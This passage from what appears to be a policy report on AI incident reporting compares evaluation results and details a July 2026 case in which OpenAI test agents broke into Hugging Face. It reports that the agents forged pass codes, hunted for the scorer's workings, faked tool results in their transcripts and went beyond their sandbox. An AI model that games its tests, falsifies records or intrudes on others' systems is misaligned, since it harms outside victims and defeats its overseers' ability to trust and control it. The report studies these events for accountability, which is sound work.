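Ten runs of each checkpoint are too few to tell whether the two are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65% for the earlier checkpoint and from about 26% to 88% for the later one. With 3 successes for the earlier checkpoint, the later one would have needed 9 out of 10 to bring *p* below the usual cut-off of 0.05. If AISI had done 40 runs of each and found the same rates (12 and 24 successes), *p* would have been about 0.01.

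OpenAI's system card gave a success rate of 12% (60 of 499 samples) for GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks, while AISI's later account gave 29.2%. AISI's figures for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, 29.2% and 6.3%, would both fit 48 runs per model, with 14 and 3 successes. If AISI did use 48 runs, a gap this large between the two Astra figures would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The test or the checkpoint therefore probably differed, and a reader would have to ask AISI which it was.

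### Tracing differences in the HELM results

When two organisations have kept every question and answer, a reader can look directly for the cause of a difference in their results. Batzner and colleagues tried this with Stanford's published HELM results. They reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three older open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, for a total of 42 comparisons. They matched the questions by a hash of the prompt and its first correct answer, then counted how often the two scores for a question were the same.

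Three of the 42 comparisons failed because the two sides had no questions in common. All three came from a test in which the model decides whether two shop listings describe the same product. Both sides had 1,000 questions with the same position numbers, and both had used the same source files, instructions and random seed. But one side had used a newer version of pandas, a software library for handling tables, which put the rows in a different order, so the same seed picked different listings. Batzner and colleagues confirmed this by running both versions, each of which reproduced one side's questions.

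Matching the questions by number would have produced 1,000 false matches, because the numbers identified positions in a list that had changed. The hashes were computed from the questions, so comparing them revealed the problem immediately.

The largest disagreement among the other 39 comparisons was for Pythia on a test of logical reasoning. HELM's published score was zero, while the new run got some questions right. The shared records showed that Pythia's answers were blank, but not why. HELM's more detailed files showed that the model had replied, but that each reply began with a line break, which HELM treated as a signal to stop. HELM therefore discarded everything after the line break and marked the empty answer wrong. The original run had gone through a hosting company, Together AI, while the new one used Hugging Face's software on a local machine.

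On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed for each model. Here the cause was probably chance, because the test uses a temperature of 1, which makes the model's answers vary. If a model has a probability *p* of getting a question right, two independent runs give the same score with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

At *p* = 0.1, for example, both runs are right 1% of the time and both are wrong 81% of the time, so they agree 82% of the time. Agreement of 92% would fit a *p* of about 0.04 for every question. It would also fit a higher average *p* if some questions were much easier than others, since runs rarely disagree about very easy or very hard questions. The two methods differed slightly, because the published files kept one answer per question and the new run kept five.

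Some smaller differences remained, mostly for Pythia. In these cases, the model had given different, non-blank answers to the same questions. Batzner and colleagues suspected the software that served the model, but could not separate its effect from those of a different checkpoint, numerical precision or tokenizer (the program that splits text into pieces). If the original run had included a hash of the weights and a full list of software versions, they could have ruled out most of these explanations.

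### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August under the title *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards for the other, so the results don't exactly describe the systems customers were using.

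The companies agreed about some of OpenAI's models. OpenAI found that o3 and o4-mini resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) better than the two Claude models. Anthropic judged o3 to be at least as well behaved overall as its own models. This agreement is fairly convincing because the companies used different tests and Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise a competitor.

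OpenAI's jailbreak results and Anthropic's misuse results do not contradict each other, although each set seems to favour the developer that ran the tests. The jailbreak comparison is mainly about o3 and o4-mini. In the misuse tests, Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than the Claude models to help simulated users with harmful tasks. The methods also differed, since Anthropic relied heavily on long simulated conversations run by an automated auditor.

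In OpenAI's hallucination test, the ranking of models can depend on the definition of reliability. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more questions but also made more errors. A reader who defines reliability as the fewest false statements would prefer Claude, while one who counts only correct answers might prefer o3, even if both accept the same results.

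Because each company used its own tests, the exercise could reveal blind spots but could hardly produce a direct conflict. Almost any disagreement would have gone no further than the second check. In a repeat, both companies could run the same test on the same checkpoint without first seeing each other's results. If their scores differed by more than chance would explain, readers would learn something about how far to trust the companies as well as the models.

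### Disputes, corrections and retractions

Once people know why two records conflict, somebody has to decide what to do with them. The best rule depends on what people disagree about:

| What people disagree about | Rule | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Two valid results from different methods | Keep both | Every Eval Ever |
| A result that contains a clear error | Add a corrected record, or mark the old one as retracted | Every Eval Ever |
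| Whether something is a flaw at all | Keep the record and mark it as disputed | CVE |
| How serious a flaw is | Show each rating with its author | Vulnerability databases |
| What happened and why | Have an independent investigator decide | Accident investigation |

Batzner and colleagues have written rules for correcting and retracting records in their Every Eval Ever repository, though nobody had disputed a record by the time they published the rules. The rules forbid deleting or rewriting an accepted record, because somebody may already have used it in an analysis. To correct a mistake such as a mistyped model name, a contributor adds a new record, and the two records link to each other. If the source data was faulty, the maintainers mark the record as retracted and give a short reason.

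The maintainers won't decide which of two methodologically valid runs is correct. In their worked example, an agent's developers complain that a leaderboard used an outdated harness, and another contributor wants to keep the score as a record of what the leaderboard published. The maintainers would keep the score, mark it as disputed, link to the discussion and invite the developers to submit a new result.

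This is a good rule for test scores, because both runs happened and readers may need either of them. But adding a "disputed" or "superseded" note to a file changes its hash, so a signature on the original file would no longer match. It would be safer to put such notes in a separate signed file that quotes the record's identifier.

The CVE programme adds a "disputed" tag when people disagree about whether something is a flaw. If a CVE number turns out to be a duplicate or a mistake, the programme marks it as "rejected" but leaves it in the list, so that people who find it in an old report can see what happened to it.

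In 2023, somebody obtained the identifier CVE-2020-19909 for a bug in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. If a user set an extremely long delay between retries, curl could retry too soon. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated the bug 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, objected that it wasn't a security problem. The CVE programme kept the record but marked it as disputed, and the NVD later cut its rating to 3.3.

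The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has shown its own ratings next to those from the organisations that assigned identifiers to the flaws. Each rating comes with a short code listing the judgements behind it, such as whether an attacker needs an account on the system. When the same flaw is rated both 9.8 and 3.3, a reader can compare the codes to see which judgements differ. AI incident databases could do the same with their ratings of harm.

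Organisations also correct their own reports. OpenAI (2026) added dated updates on 29 July and 26 August to its first statement about the Hugging Face intrusion. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that such updates are not a failure of public reporting, but silent changes would be. Readers should compare the latest version of each account, because older versions can suggest conflicts that have already been resolved. For example, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from 16 July, gives the attacker's model as unknown, which would appear to conflict with OpenAI's later statement.

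Disagreements about what caused an event are harder to resolve, because keeping both explanations doesn't help anyone prevent the next event. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) settles these disagreements. The airline and the manufacturer help gather the facts, but only the board decides the probable cause. No organization that investigates AI incidents has comparable powers.

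METR and Redwood Research came closest in the Hugging Face case, but OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from their report. Greenblatt and two METR investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to answer. Checking the claims in OpenAI's own report was outside their scope. They acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions beyond what they note in the text.

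In a LessWrong comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one reader called the investigation's terms extremely restrictive and asked for NTSB-level access and editorial independence, while the investigators praised OpenAI for inviting them back twice and giving them more data when they pointed out gaps. Both views are reasonable, but METR and Redwood produced a second account of the incident and did not rule on whether the first was correct.

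### Three accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion is a good test of the five checks because the victim, the developer and outside investigators all described it at length. They had no shared incident number, so the companies first had to confirm that they were looking at the same event.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's staff found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July in files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account at the outside service.

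The server name was especially strong evidence. Another attacker could have found some of the credentials that the agents used, because they were already exposed on the internet, but few attackers would have had a reason to involve an OpenAI server. A shared identifier couldn't have made this first connection, because neither company yet knew that the other was investigating the same incident, but it would have helped everyone who wrote about the incident afterwards.

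With the referent settled, the accounts compare like this:

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Recorded actions from 9 to 13 July, with about two and a half days inside its systems | Relevant events from 8 July; break-in from 11 to 13 July | Message board from 8 July; attack from 11 July; access ended on 13 July | Agreement on the break-in, different starting points |
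| Number of agents | No count in its first disclosure | Agents running on two models | About 1,200 on the main message board, about 700 of them in the attack | Silence in Hugging Face's disclosure; OpenAI's "two" counts models, not agents |
| Motive | To steal the test's solutions | To solve the test's tasks, partly by finding solutions | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked | Agreement that the agents wanted to pass the test, difference about what they were looking for |
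| Evidence seen | About 17,600 recovered actions | Records from its own systems | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files | Different evidence, with some overlap between OpenAI and METR |

Hugging Face's technical timeline gives two durations for the attack, the longer of which includes earlier actions that Hugging Face reconstructed from logs on an outside computer the agents used. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the longer period, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, or about four and a half days. skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the shorter one, "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure". OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to between 11 and 13 July, which fits the shorter period, and METR and Redwood's dates for the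 attack agree.

A press report can also create an apparent conflict. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes METR and Redwood's review as covering only 7 to 13 July, while the investigators give their scope as 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI allowed them to examine the longer period, but most of their evidence comes from the shorter one.

Agent counts also depend on definitions. METR and Redwood count about 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack, but they also write that over 90% of 533 agents joined the attack. The 533 include only agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them is at least 480 agents, and others joined later, so the figures are compatible. Hugging Face's 16 July disclosure mentions a swarm of short-lived sandboxes and many thousands of actions but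 doesn't estimate how many agents were behind them, so it neither supports nor contradicts METR and Redwood's count.

OpenAI's report may also explain why some journalists counted three models and others two. It names two models in the attack on Hugging Face, the internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model used material left over from the earlier activity to break into more of OpenAI's own systems. Someone who treated the attack and the later break-in as one incident would count three models.

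Names caused confusion even within the investigation. Investigators from METR and Redwood at first thought that "PHASEONE", a word that often appeared on the message board, meant a phase of the agents' project. They didn't learn that it was an agent's name until their third visit to OpenAI.

The main remaining disagreement is about the agents' motive. Hugging Face believed that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. Fortune (2026) and Schneier repeat this explanation, but both relied on Hugging Face's account, so they don't independently confirm it. Hugging Face could see what the agents did but not their reasoning, and it presented this explanation as a belief.

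Greenblatt and the METR investigators, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes that would prove they had completed their tasks. The agents didn't use the codes, because they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any that cheated. They hoped Hugging Face's systems would contain other runs of the test, which might show them how the scorer worked. The investigators understand that OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

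This makes METR and Redwood's explanation more convincing than Hugging Face's, since agents that already had the answers had little reason to steal them. But the evidence has weaknesses. The investigators had six days on site and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained tool results faked by the agents recorded in them. The fakes the investigators noticed were small tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

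OpenAI's account is closer to METR and Redwood's than the table suggests. It describes the agents as trying to solve their tasks and looking for models, datasets and solutions that might help. It also drew partly on METR and Redwood's work, so agreement between the two accounts isn't fully independent evidence. The agents cheated to get a passing score, which defeated the tasks' purpose of measuring hacking skill. OpenAI's summary of the report can therefore call their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" without contradicting its description of agents trying to solve those tasks.

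The 700 agents may have had different motives. Some could have wanted solutions while others wanted to understand the scorer, and many seem to have joined partly to help their "peers". Someone with access to the transcripts could measure this by picking 100 of the attacking agents at random and having two people separately label the reason each agent gave when it joined. The margin of error for each reason would be at most about 10 percentage points. OpenAI could publish the totals without releasing the transcripts.

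Even a perfect count would cover only the reasons the agents wrote down. To find out why the models behaved this way, METR wants investigators to be able to search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder. A more thorough investigation could retrain a model without certain parts of the data and see whether it still attacked systems outside its test.

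## Who would assign the identifiers, and why developers might not share

OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out in July that they were investigating the same attack, but neither published a shared identifier that later investigators, journalists and officials could cite. Even if organisations number their own models, runs and incidents, someone still has to assign each organisation a prefix, and whoever does that decides who may join.

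### The candidates

Nobody has this job for AI yet. The obvious candidates are:

| Candidate | What it has done | What it could number | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux Foundation | Published a draft for an exchange of AI incident reports, called SAFE | Prefixes, and incidents reported to the exchange | The exchange doesn't seem to be running |
| Frontier Model Forum | Piloted information sharing among six large developers | Flaws that affect several developers | Its members would be numbering their own failures |
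| AI Incident Database | Numbered public incidents for years | Public incidents | It depends mostly on news reports |
| OECD | Drawn up a common form and built a news monitor | Prefixes for national authorities | Its monitor can split one event into two |
| National AI institutes | Tested models and published results | Their own test runs | They can't make developers use their numbers |
| Regulators | Received filings that the law requires | Those filings | Each covers one territory |

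Researchers who find a flaw often tell only one developer, or nobody, even when other companies' models have it too. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) called for a new Disclosure Coordination Center to pass flaw reports to everyone affected. No such centre seems to exist, though FLARE-AI's software can now do some of the routing.

The best organisation to assign the identifiers depends on what the reports are for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes the policy goal among seven dimensions of such a system. A body that wants companies to admit near misses needs their trust, while one that enforces the law needs the power to demand records, and it would be hard for one organisation to have both. A third party that neither collects near-miss reports nor enforces the law could therefore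 manage the list of prefixes. The Linux Foundation would be a reasonable choice, since it already hosts the SPDX standard and OpenSSF.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents, tell the organisations affected, and publish advice on recurring faults. The Linux Foundation published the draft for comment on 4 August 2026. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting for the Open Secure AI Alliance, which had more than 120 members by then. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). So the proposal would not have bound the two developers whose break-ins had prompted it.

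According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would report an incident if an AI system:

- accessed or exploited somebody else's system without authorisation;
- breached confidential information; or
- kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission.

They would also report certain near misses. For each incident, they would preserve the prompts, traces of the agent's actions, its tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* adds human interventions to this list.

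The draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A developer could explain that its agent had mistaken a real company for part of a simulation, but would still have to report the break-in. Axios and Cybersecurity Dive give these deadlines:

| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible data exposure |
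| 4 business days | Send SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Report on progress with fixing the problem |

OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face on Monday 20 July. If these rules had applied to OpenAI from that day, its confidential report would have been due on 24 July, its preliminary public report on 19 August, and its update on 18 October. Its full report came out on 26 August, but its 21 July statement might have met the 30-day deadline for the preliminary report.

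Press accounts of the draft don't mention incident numbers. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that existing ways of disclosing software flaws don't suit AI agents. He points out that when a model uses access it shouldn't have had, there may be no patch to issue and "no vulnerability identifier to publish". He is right that a CVE number often wouldn't suit such an event, but the event could still have an incident number. The alliance could add a field for one while the draft is open to changes.

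Under the draft, SAFE would also review everything around the model, including its safeguards, tools, monitoring and human operators (Linux Foundation, *Proposing the SAFE Working Group*, 2026). SAFE's records would therefore need to identify the deployed system, because the model's name alone would leave out most of these parts.

No single vendor is supposed to control SAFE's findings, and government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". Independence from vendors may be hard to achieve, though. Nvidia introduced the alliance and has agreed to buy Hugging Face, so one of the five companies that led the drafting may soon own another.

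SAFE does not seem to have started work. In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed it as the current request for comments. The Linux Foundation took over stewardship of the alliance that month. By December, the alliance's members had helped build a set of tools for assessing models' risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), but no final version of SAFE seems to have appeared.

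The three absent developers may set up their own body. *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ* (2026), a summary in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo of reporting by The Information, gives its working name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. It would turn the companies' safety promises into testable standards, and might open by early 2027. The companies had not decided whether it would test models itself. If SAFE and SAFA both go ahead and both number incidents, their identifiers will need clearly different prefixes because the two names are easy to confuse.

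### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous, mostly voluntary and goes in several directions. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets a stated threshold. Incident response is the urgent work of containing an event and recovering from it.

The Hugging Face attack could have involved responding, reporting and sharing. The two companies were responding when they compared stolen credentials in July. Filing with California would have been reporting, and briefing other developers on how the agents got out would have been sharing. One incident number could have linked the records from all three.

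The Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in a voluntary exchange can trigger a legal duty to report. It also warns against deadlines that assume the cause is already known. Incident numbers avoid the deadline problem, because a developer can assign one on the first day and add the cause months later. The concern about legal duties is harder to address, because a regulator can ask why a number appears in a voluntary exchange but not in its own files. Companies might then avoid numbering borderline events unless the rules make clear that having a number doesn't mean an event was reportable.

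The Forum's advice deserves some caution, because its members are the companies that would have to file the reports, and they benefit from narrow definitions. The Forum also says the first year of its sharing agreement led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but doesn't describe any.

SAFE would combine features of sharing and reporting, which the Forum treats as separate. Joining would be voluntary, as with sharing, but members would then have fixed triggers and deadlines, as with reporting.

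### What the law requires

Testing before release can't reveal every danger. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, therefore argue for a system like the ones that collect reports of adverse events in healthcare and transport. The European Union, California and New York have each made some AI incident reports compulsory, on different terms:

| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Minimum contents |
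|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to health, property or the environment | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Relevant information and possible corrective measures |
| EU Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act | The Act's serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | The same | The model involved, dates, harm, victims and chain of events, among other things |
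| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident, which mostly means death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Cal OES, or an authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | Date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Broadly similar to California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Date, why the event qualifies and a short description |

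California exempts these reports from its public records law, and the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. These protections make it easier for developers to be frank, but they also prevent outside researchers from matching the filings to public records.

None of the minimum contents includes the model's exact version or another organisation's number for the incident. The Code comes closest, since its minimum contents include which model was involved. A developer could comply in California by writing that "an internal model" had caused an injury on a certain date. Officials could fix this without changing any definition by adding optional fields to their forms for the checkpoint, the deployed system and other known incident numbers.

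The Hugging Face attack shows how much reporting triggers can differ. It would be reportable under SAFE's draft, but a California official judged that it didn't meet SB 53's threshold. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* finds that the only part of the AI Act's definition that might apply is "serious harm to property". Since "property" there seems to mean physical objects, the attack probably wouldn't count. The Code's category for cybersecurity breaches might cover it. In a separate commentary, LawAI is less certain than the official about American state laws, and argues that basic incident reporting shouldn't depend on so many disputed conditions.

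A single American standard would mean fewer filings for each incident. Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, supporting common federal standards for incident reporting. But the draft bill he was defending would also have overridden some state laws, and Zvi thinks it offered far too little in return. A shared identifier would give some of the benefit without a new federal law, because California and New York could keep different thresholds and still tell when they had received reports of the same event.

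### Patterns that no developer can see alone

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested whether reporting triggers catch the incidents they should. They built a flowchart with eight criteria that sorts incidents into "escalate", "alert" or "discard". They applied it to ten documented incidents, asking at which step each would have triggered action and what evidence was available at the time. Then they changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change. Five incidents ended in "escalate", two in "alert" and three in "discard".

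One criterion groups incidents that share a cause. People used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of people who had not consented, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might score 2 or 3 on the five-point severity scale, but millions together score 4 or 5. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act has a working rule for adding up small incidents in this way, but EU rules require banks and other financial firms to combine technology failures with the same root cause.

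When a pattern spans several developers, no company has all the data. Suppose a regulator requires a report once 100 incidents share a cause, and four developers have recorded 40, 35, 30 and 20 such incidents. None has to report, although the total is 125. If every developer linked its incidents to the same flaw identifier, somebody could add them up. Each incident would also need its own identifier so that duplicates could be removed. If 30 of the 125 were duplicates from customers who had complained to two companies, the true total would be 95, which is below the threshold.

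Gomez and colleagues think developers could pool the data if they made it suitably anonymous, so they do not rule out triggers of this kind. But they also found a set of influence campaigns, funded by Russian military intelligence, whose connection the AI companies' own logs would not have revealed even if pooled. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered it. A scheme for sharing identifiers should therefore let outsiders add links too.

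Some harms can't be counted as separate events. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI figures indicating that about 500,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania while using ChatGPT. They suggest monitoring the rate of such harms and reporting unusual increases, as banks do with fraud. Developers would first need common definitions. For example, Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential" in its users' conversations, which only partly overlaps with OpenAI's categories.

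The study is small, and the people who designed the criteria also judged the results. The paper also isn't quite consistent, since it says that two of the five escalated incidents reached level 4 for severity once they were grouped, but reports that neither reached it in any single category when measured against numerical descriptions. Other assessors might have reached different totals. The need for data from several developers follows from who holds the logs, so it doesn't depend on these scores.

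### Why developers might keep quiet

Gomez and colleagues note that the developer is often the only party who can see a danger before it causes harm, and also has the least reason to report it.

Liability is probably the biggest worry. A frank account of an incident could help a victim sue or a regulator impose a fine, and SAFE has no formal legal protection for companies that disclose incidents. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that the proposal had met "very little pushback", but this is weak evidence because the companies with the most to disclose had not joined. A law could bar the use of a report against whoever filed it, while leaving the original logs available to courts. If the logs were protected too, a company could shield damaging evidence by reporting it.

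Trade secrets are easier to protect, because an opaque identifier and a salted commitment reveal nothing about a model's weights. Links can still reveal, for instance, that an expensive new product is built on last year's checkpoint, but a developer could give such a link only to evaluators and regulators. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement also restricts recipients to using what they learn for listed purposes, such as evaluations, safeguards and threat detection.

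A report might also teach attackers how to repeat an incident. Software companies deal with this by reserving a CVE number while they work on a fix and publishing the details later. AI developers could do the same, but the delay needs a limit because some weaknesses in models have no complete fix, and a developer waiting for one could withhold the details forever.

Competition law can make rivals nervous about talking to each other. A lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Under the September 2026 accord, the six companies will meet regularly to set safety standards, which the Center suggests might serve as the antitrust waiver that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for. But the accord is voluntary, and a private plaintiff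 could still sue. A law would be safer, like the one Congress passed in 2015 to protect companies from antitrust claims when they shared technical signs of cyberattacks. The lawsuit concerns the pace of development, though, and exchanging incident numbers is far less likely to restrict competition than discussing release dates.

Finally, developers who look hard for incidents can appear more dangerous than those who don't. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found its first six problem runs, about one in 23,500. A company that had never looked would have reported none. Publishing the number of runs searched alongside the number of incidents would make the comparison fairer. Compulsory reporting would remove some of the advantage of staying silent, but developers would still benefit from not searching if the law covered only known incidents.

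### The aviation model

SAFE is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of mistakes and close calls from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA runs the system, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces aviation rules. NASA removes the reporter's identity before adding a report to the database. TinyFish credits this arrangement with drawing more than a million reports, and notes that SAFE has no equivalent protection.

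If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days, the FAA can still find a violation, but it will generally not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

By this standard, the break-ins at Hugging Face and at the three organisations in Anthropic's tests would probably get no protection, because the agents entered other people's systems. A near miss would be protected, such as when an agent tries a stolen password and fails. Nobody outside the company would otherwise hear about the attempt, so the public loses little if the report is protected, and other developers could learn a lot from it.

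The comparison also has a weakness, because the aviation system protects individuals, who usually have little to gain from the mistakes they report, whereas a developer may have cut corners to save money. It might make more sense to protect the engineer who reports a near miss than the employer. Longpre and Appel similarly want developers to promise legal protection to outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith.

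Removing identities can make duplicates harder to find. If a developer and its contractor both report the same near miss and SAFE removes both names, a reader may count it twice. Giving both reports the same random incident number before removing the names would prevent this. Even without names, a detailed account of an agent's escape could easily reveal whose agent it was, because there are so few leading developers.

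Justin Boitano, a vice-president at Nvidia, compares an agent's harness to a flight recorder because it has access to everything the agent does. Flight recorders belong to accident investigation, where the NTSB can read them without an airline's permission. SAFE would ask its members to keep the recordings, but it has no legal power to make other companies hand them over.

### One store or many

The best argument for a central store is that one investigator could see every developer's records. After the break-ins in Anthropic's tests, that investigator could have searched for the same misconfigured environment at other companies the same day. With separate stores, the investigator has to ask each company and wait. A central store's operator could also count incidents under a single definition and number each one on arrival.

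A central store makes duplicates easier to search for but doesn't prevent them, as VigiBase shows. The store's counts are complete only if everyone has to report, which requires laws in many countries.

Separate stores keep each organisation's confidential evidence apart, so a thief who broke into one wouldn't get details of every developer's unfixed flaws. They would also survive a funding crisis like CVE's. Who controls the record seems at least as important. If California's incident filings were the only record, the Hugging Face attack would be missing, because an official decided it didn't qualify. Hugging Face, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research each published their own account, so the public can compare several versions.

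### A shared index

A compromise would be a shared index that holds only identifiers and links. Each organisation would keep its own records, and the index would show who has them. Suppose Examplelab finds that its agent deleted the bookkeeping firm's files because of a fault in a file-management tool made by another company, and that a second developer, Otherlab, has had trouble with the same tool:

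| Identifier | Link | Other identifier | Who stated the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| aidb:512 | Same incident as | examplelab:inc-31 | The incident database |
| examplelab:inc-31 | Caused by | toolmaker:flaw-9 | Examplelab |
| otherlab:inc-8 | Caused by | toolmaker:flaw-9 | Otherlab |

Anyone can see from the index that three records cover two incidents with the same stated cause, though the index doesn't describe the accidents or name the victims. The toolmaker knows whom to contact, and a regulator can count incidents across developers without collecting their logs.

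Software security already has a similar index, GCVE, although its public website also copies the records. No such index seems to exist for AI. Running one would be cheap, and several organisations could keep copies, so no single operator could shut it down.

Confidential filings are the hardest part, because even a bare identifier shows that a filing exists. Regulators could keep a second index that only they can read, and move each entry to the public index when its case closes.

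An index also can't force companies to share their records. If Examplelab and the toolmaker blamed each other, an investigator would know which records to ask for, but both companies could refuse. For the most serious incidents, governments would still need to give someone the power to demand the evidence, as the NTSB can after a plane crash. Whoever had that power would not need a central store of records, because the index would already show who held each one.
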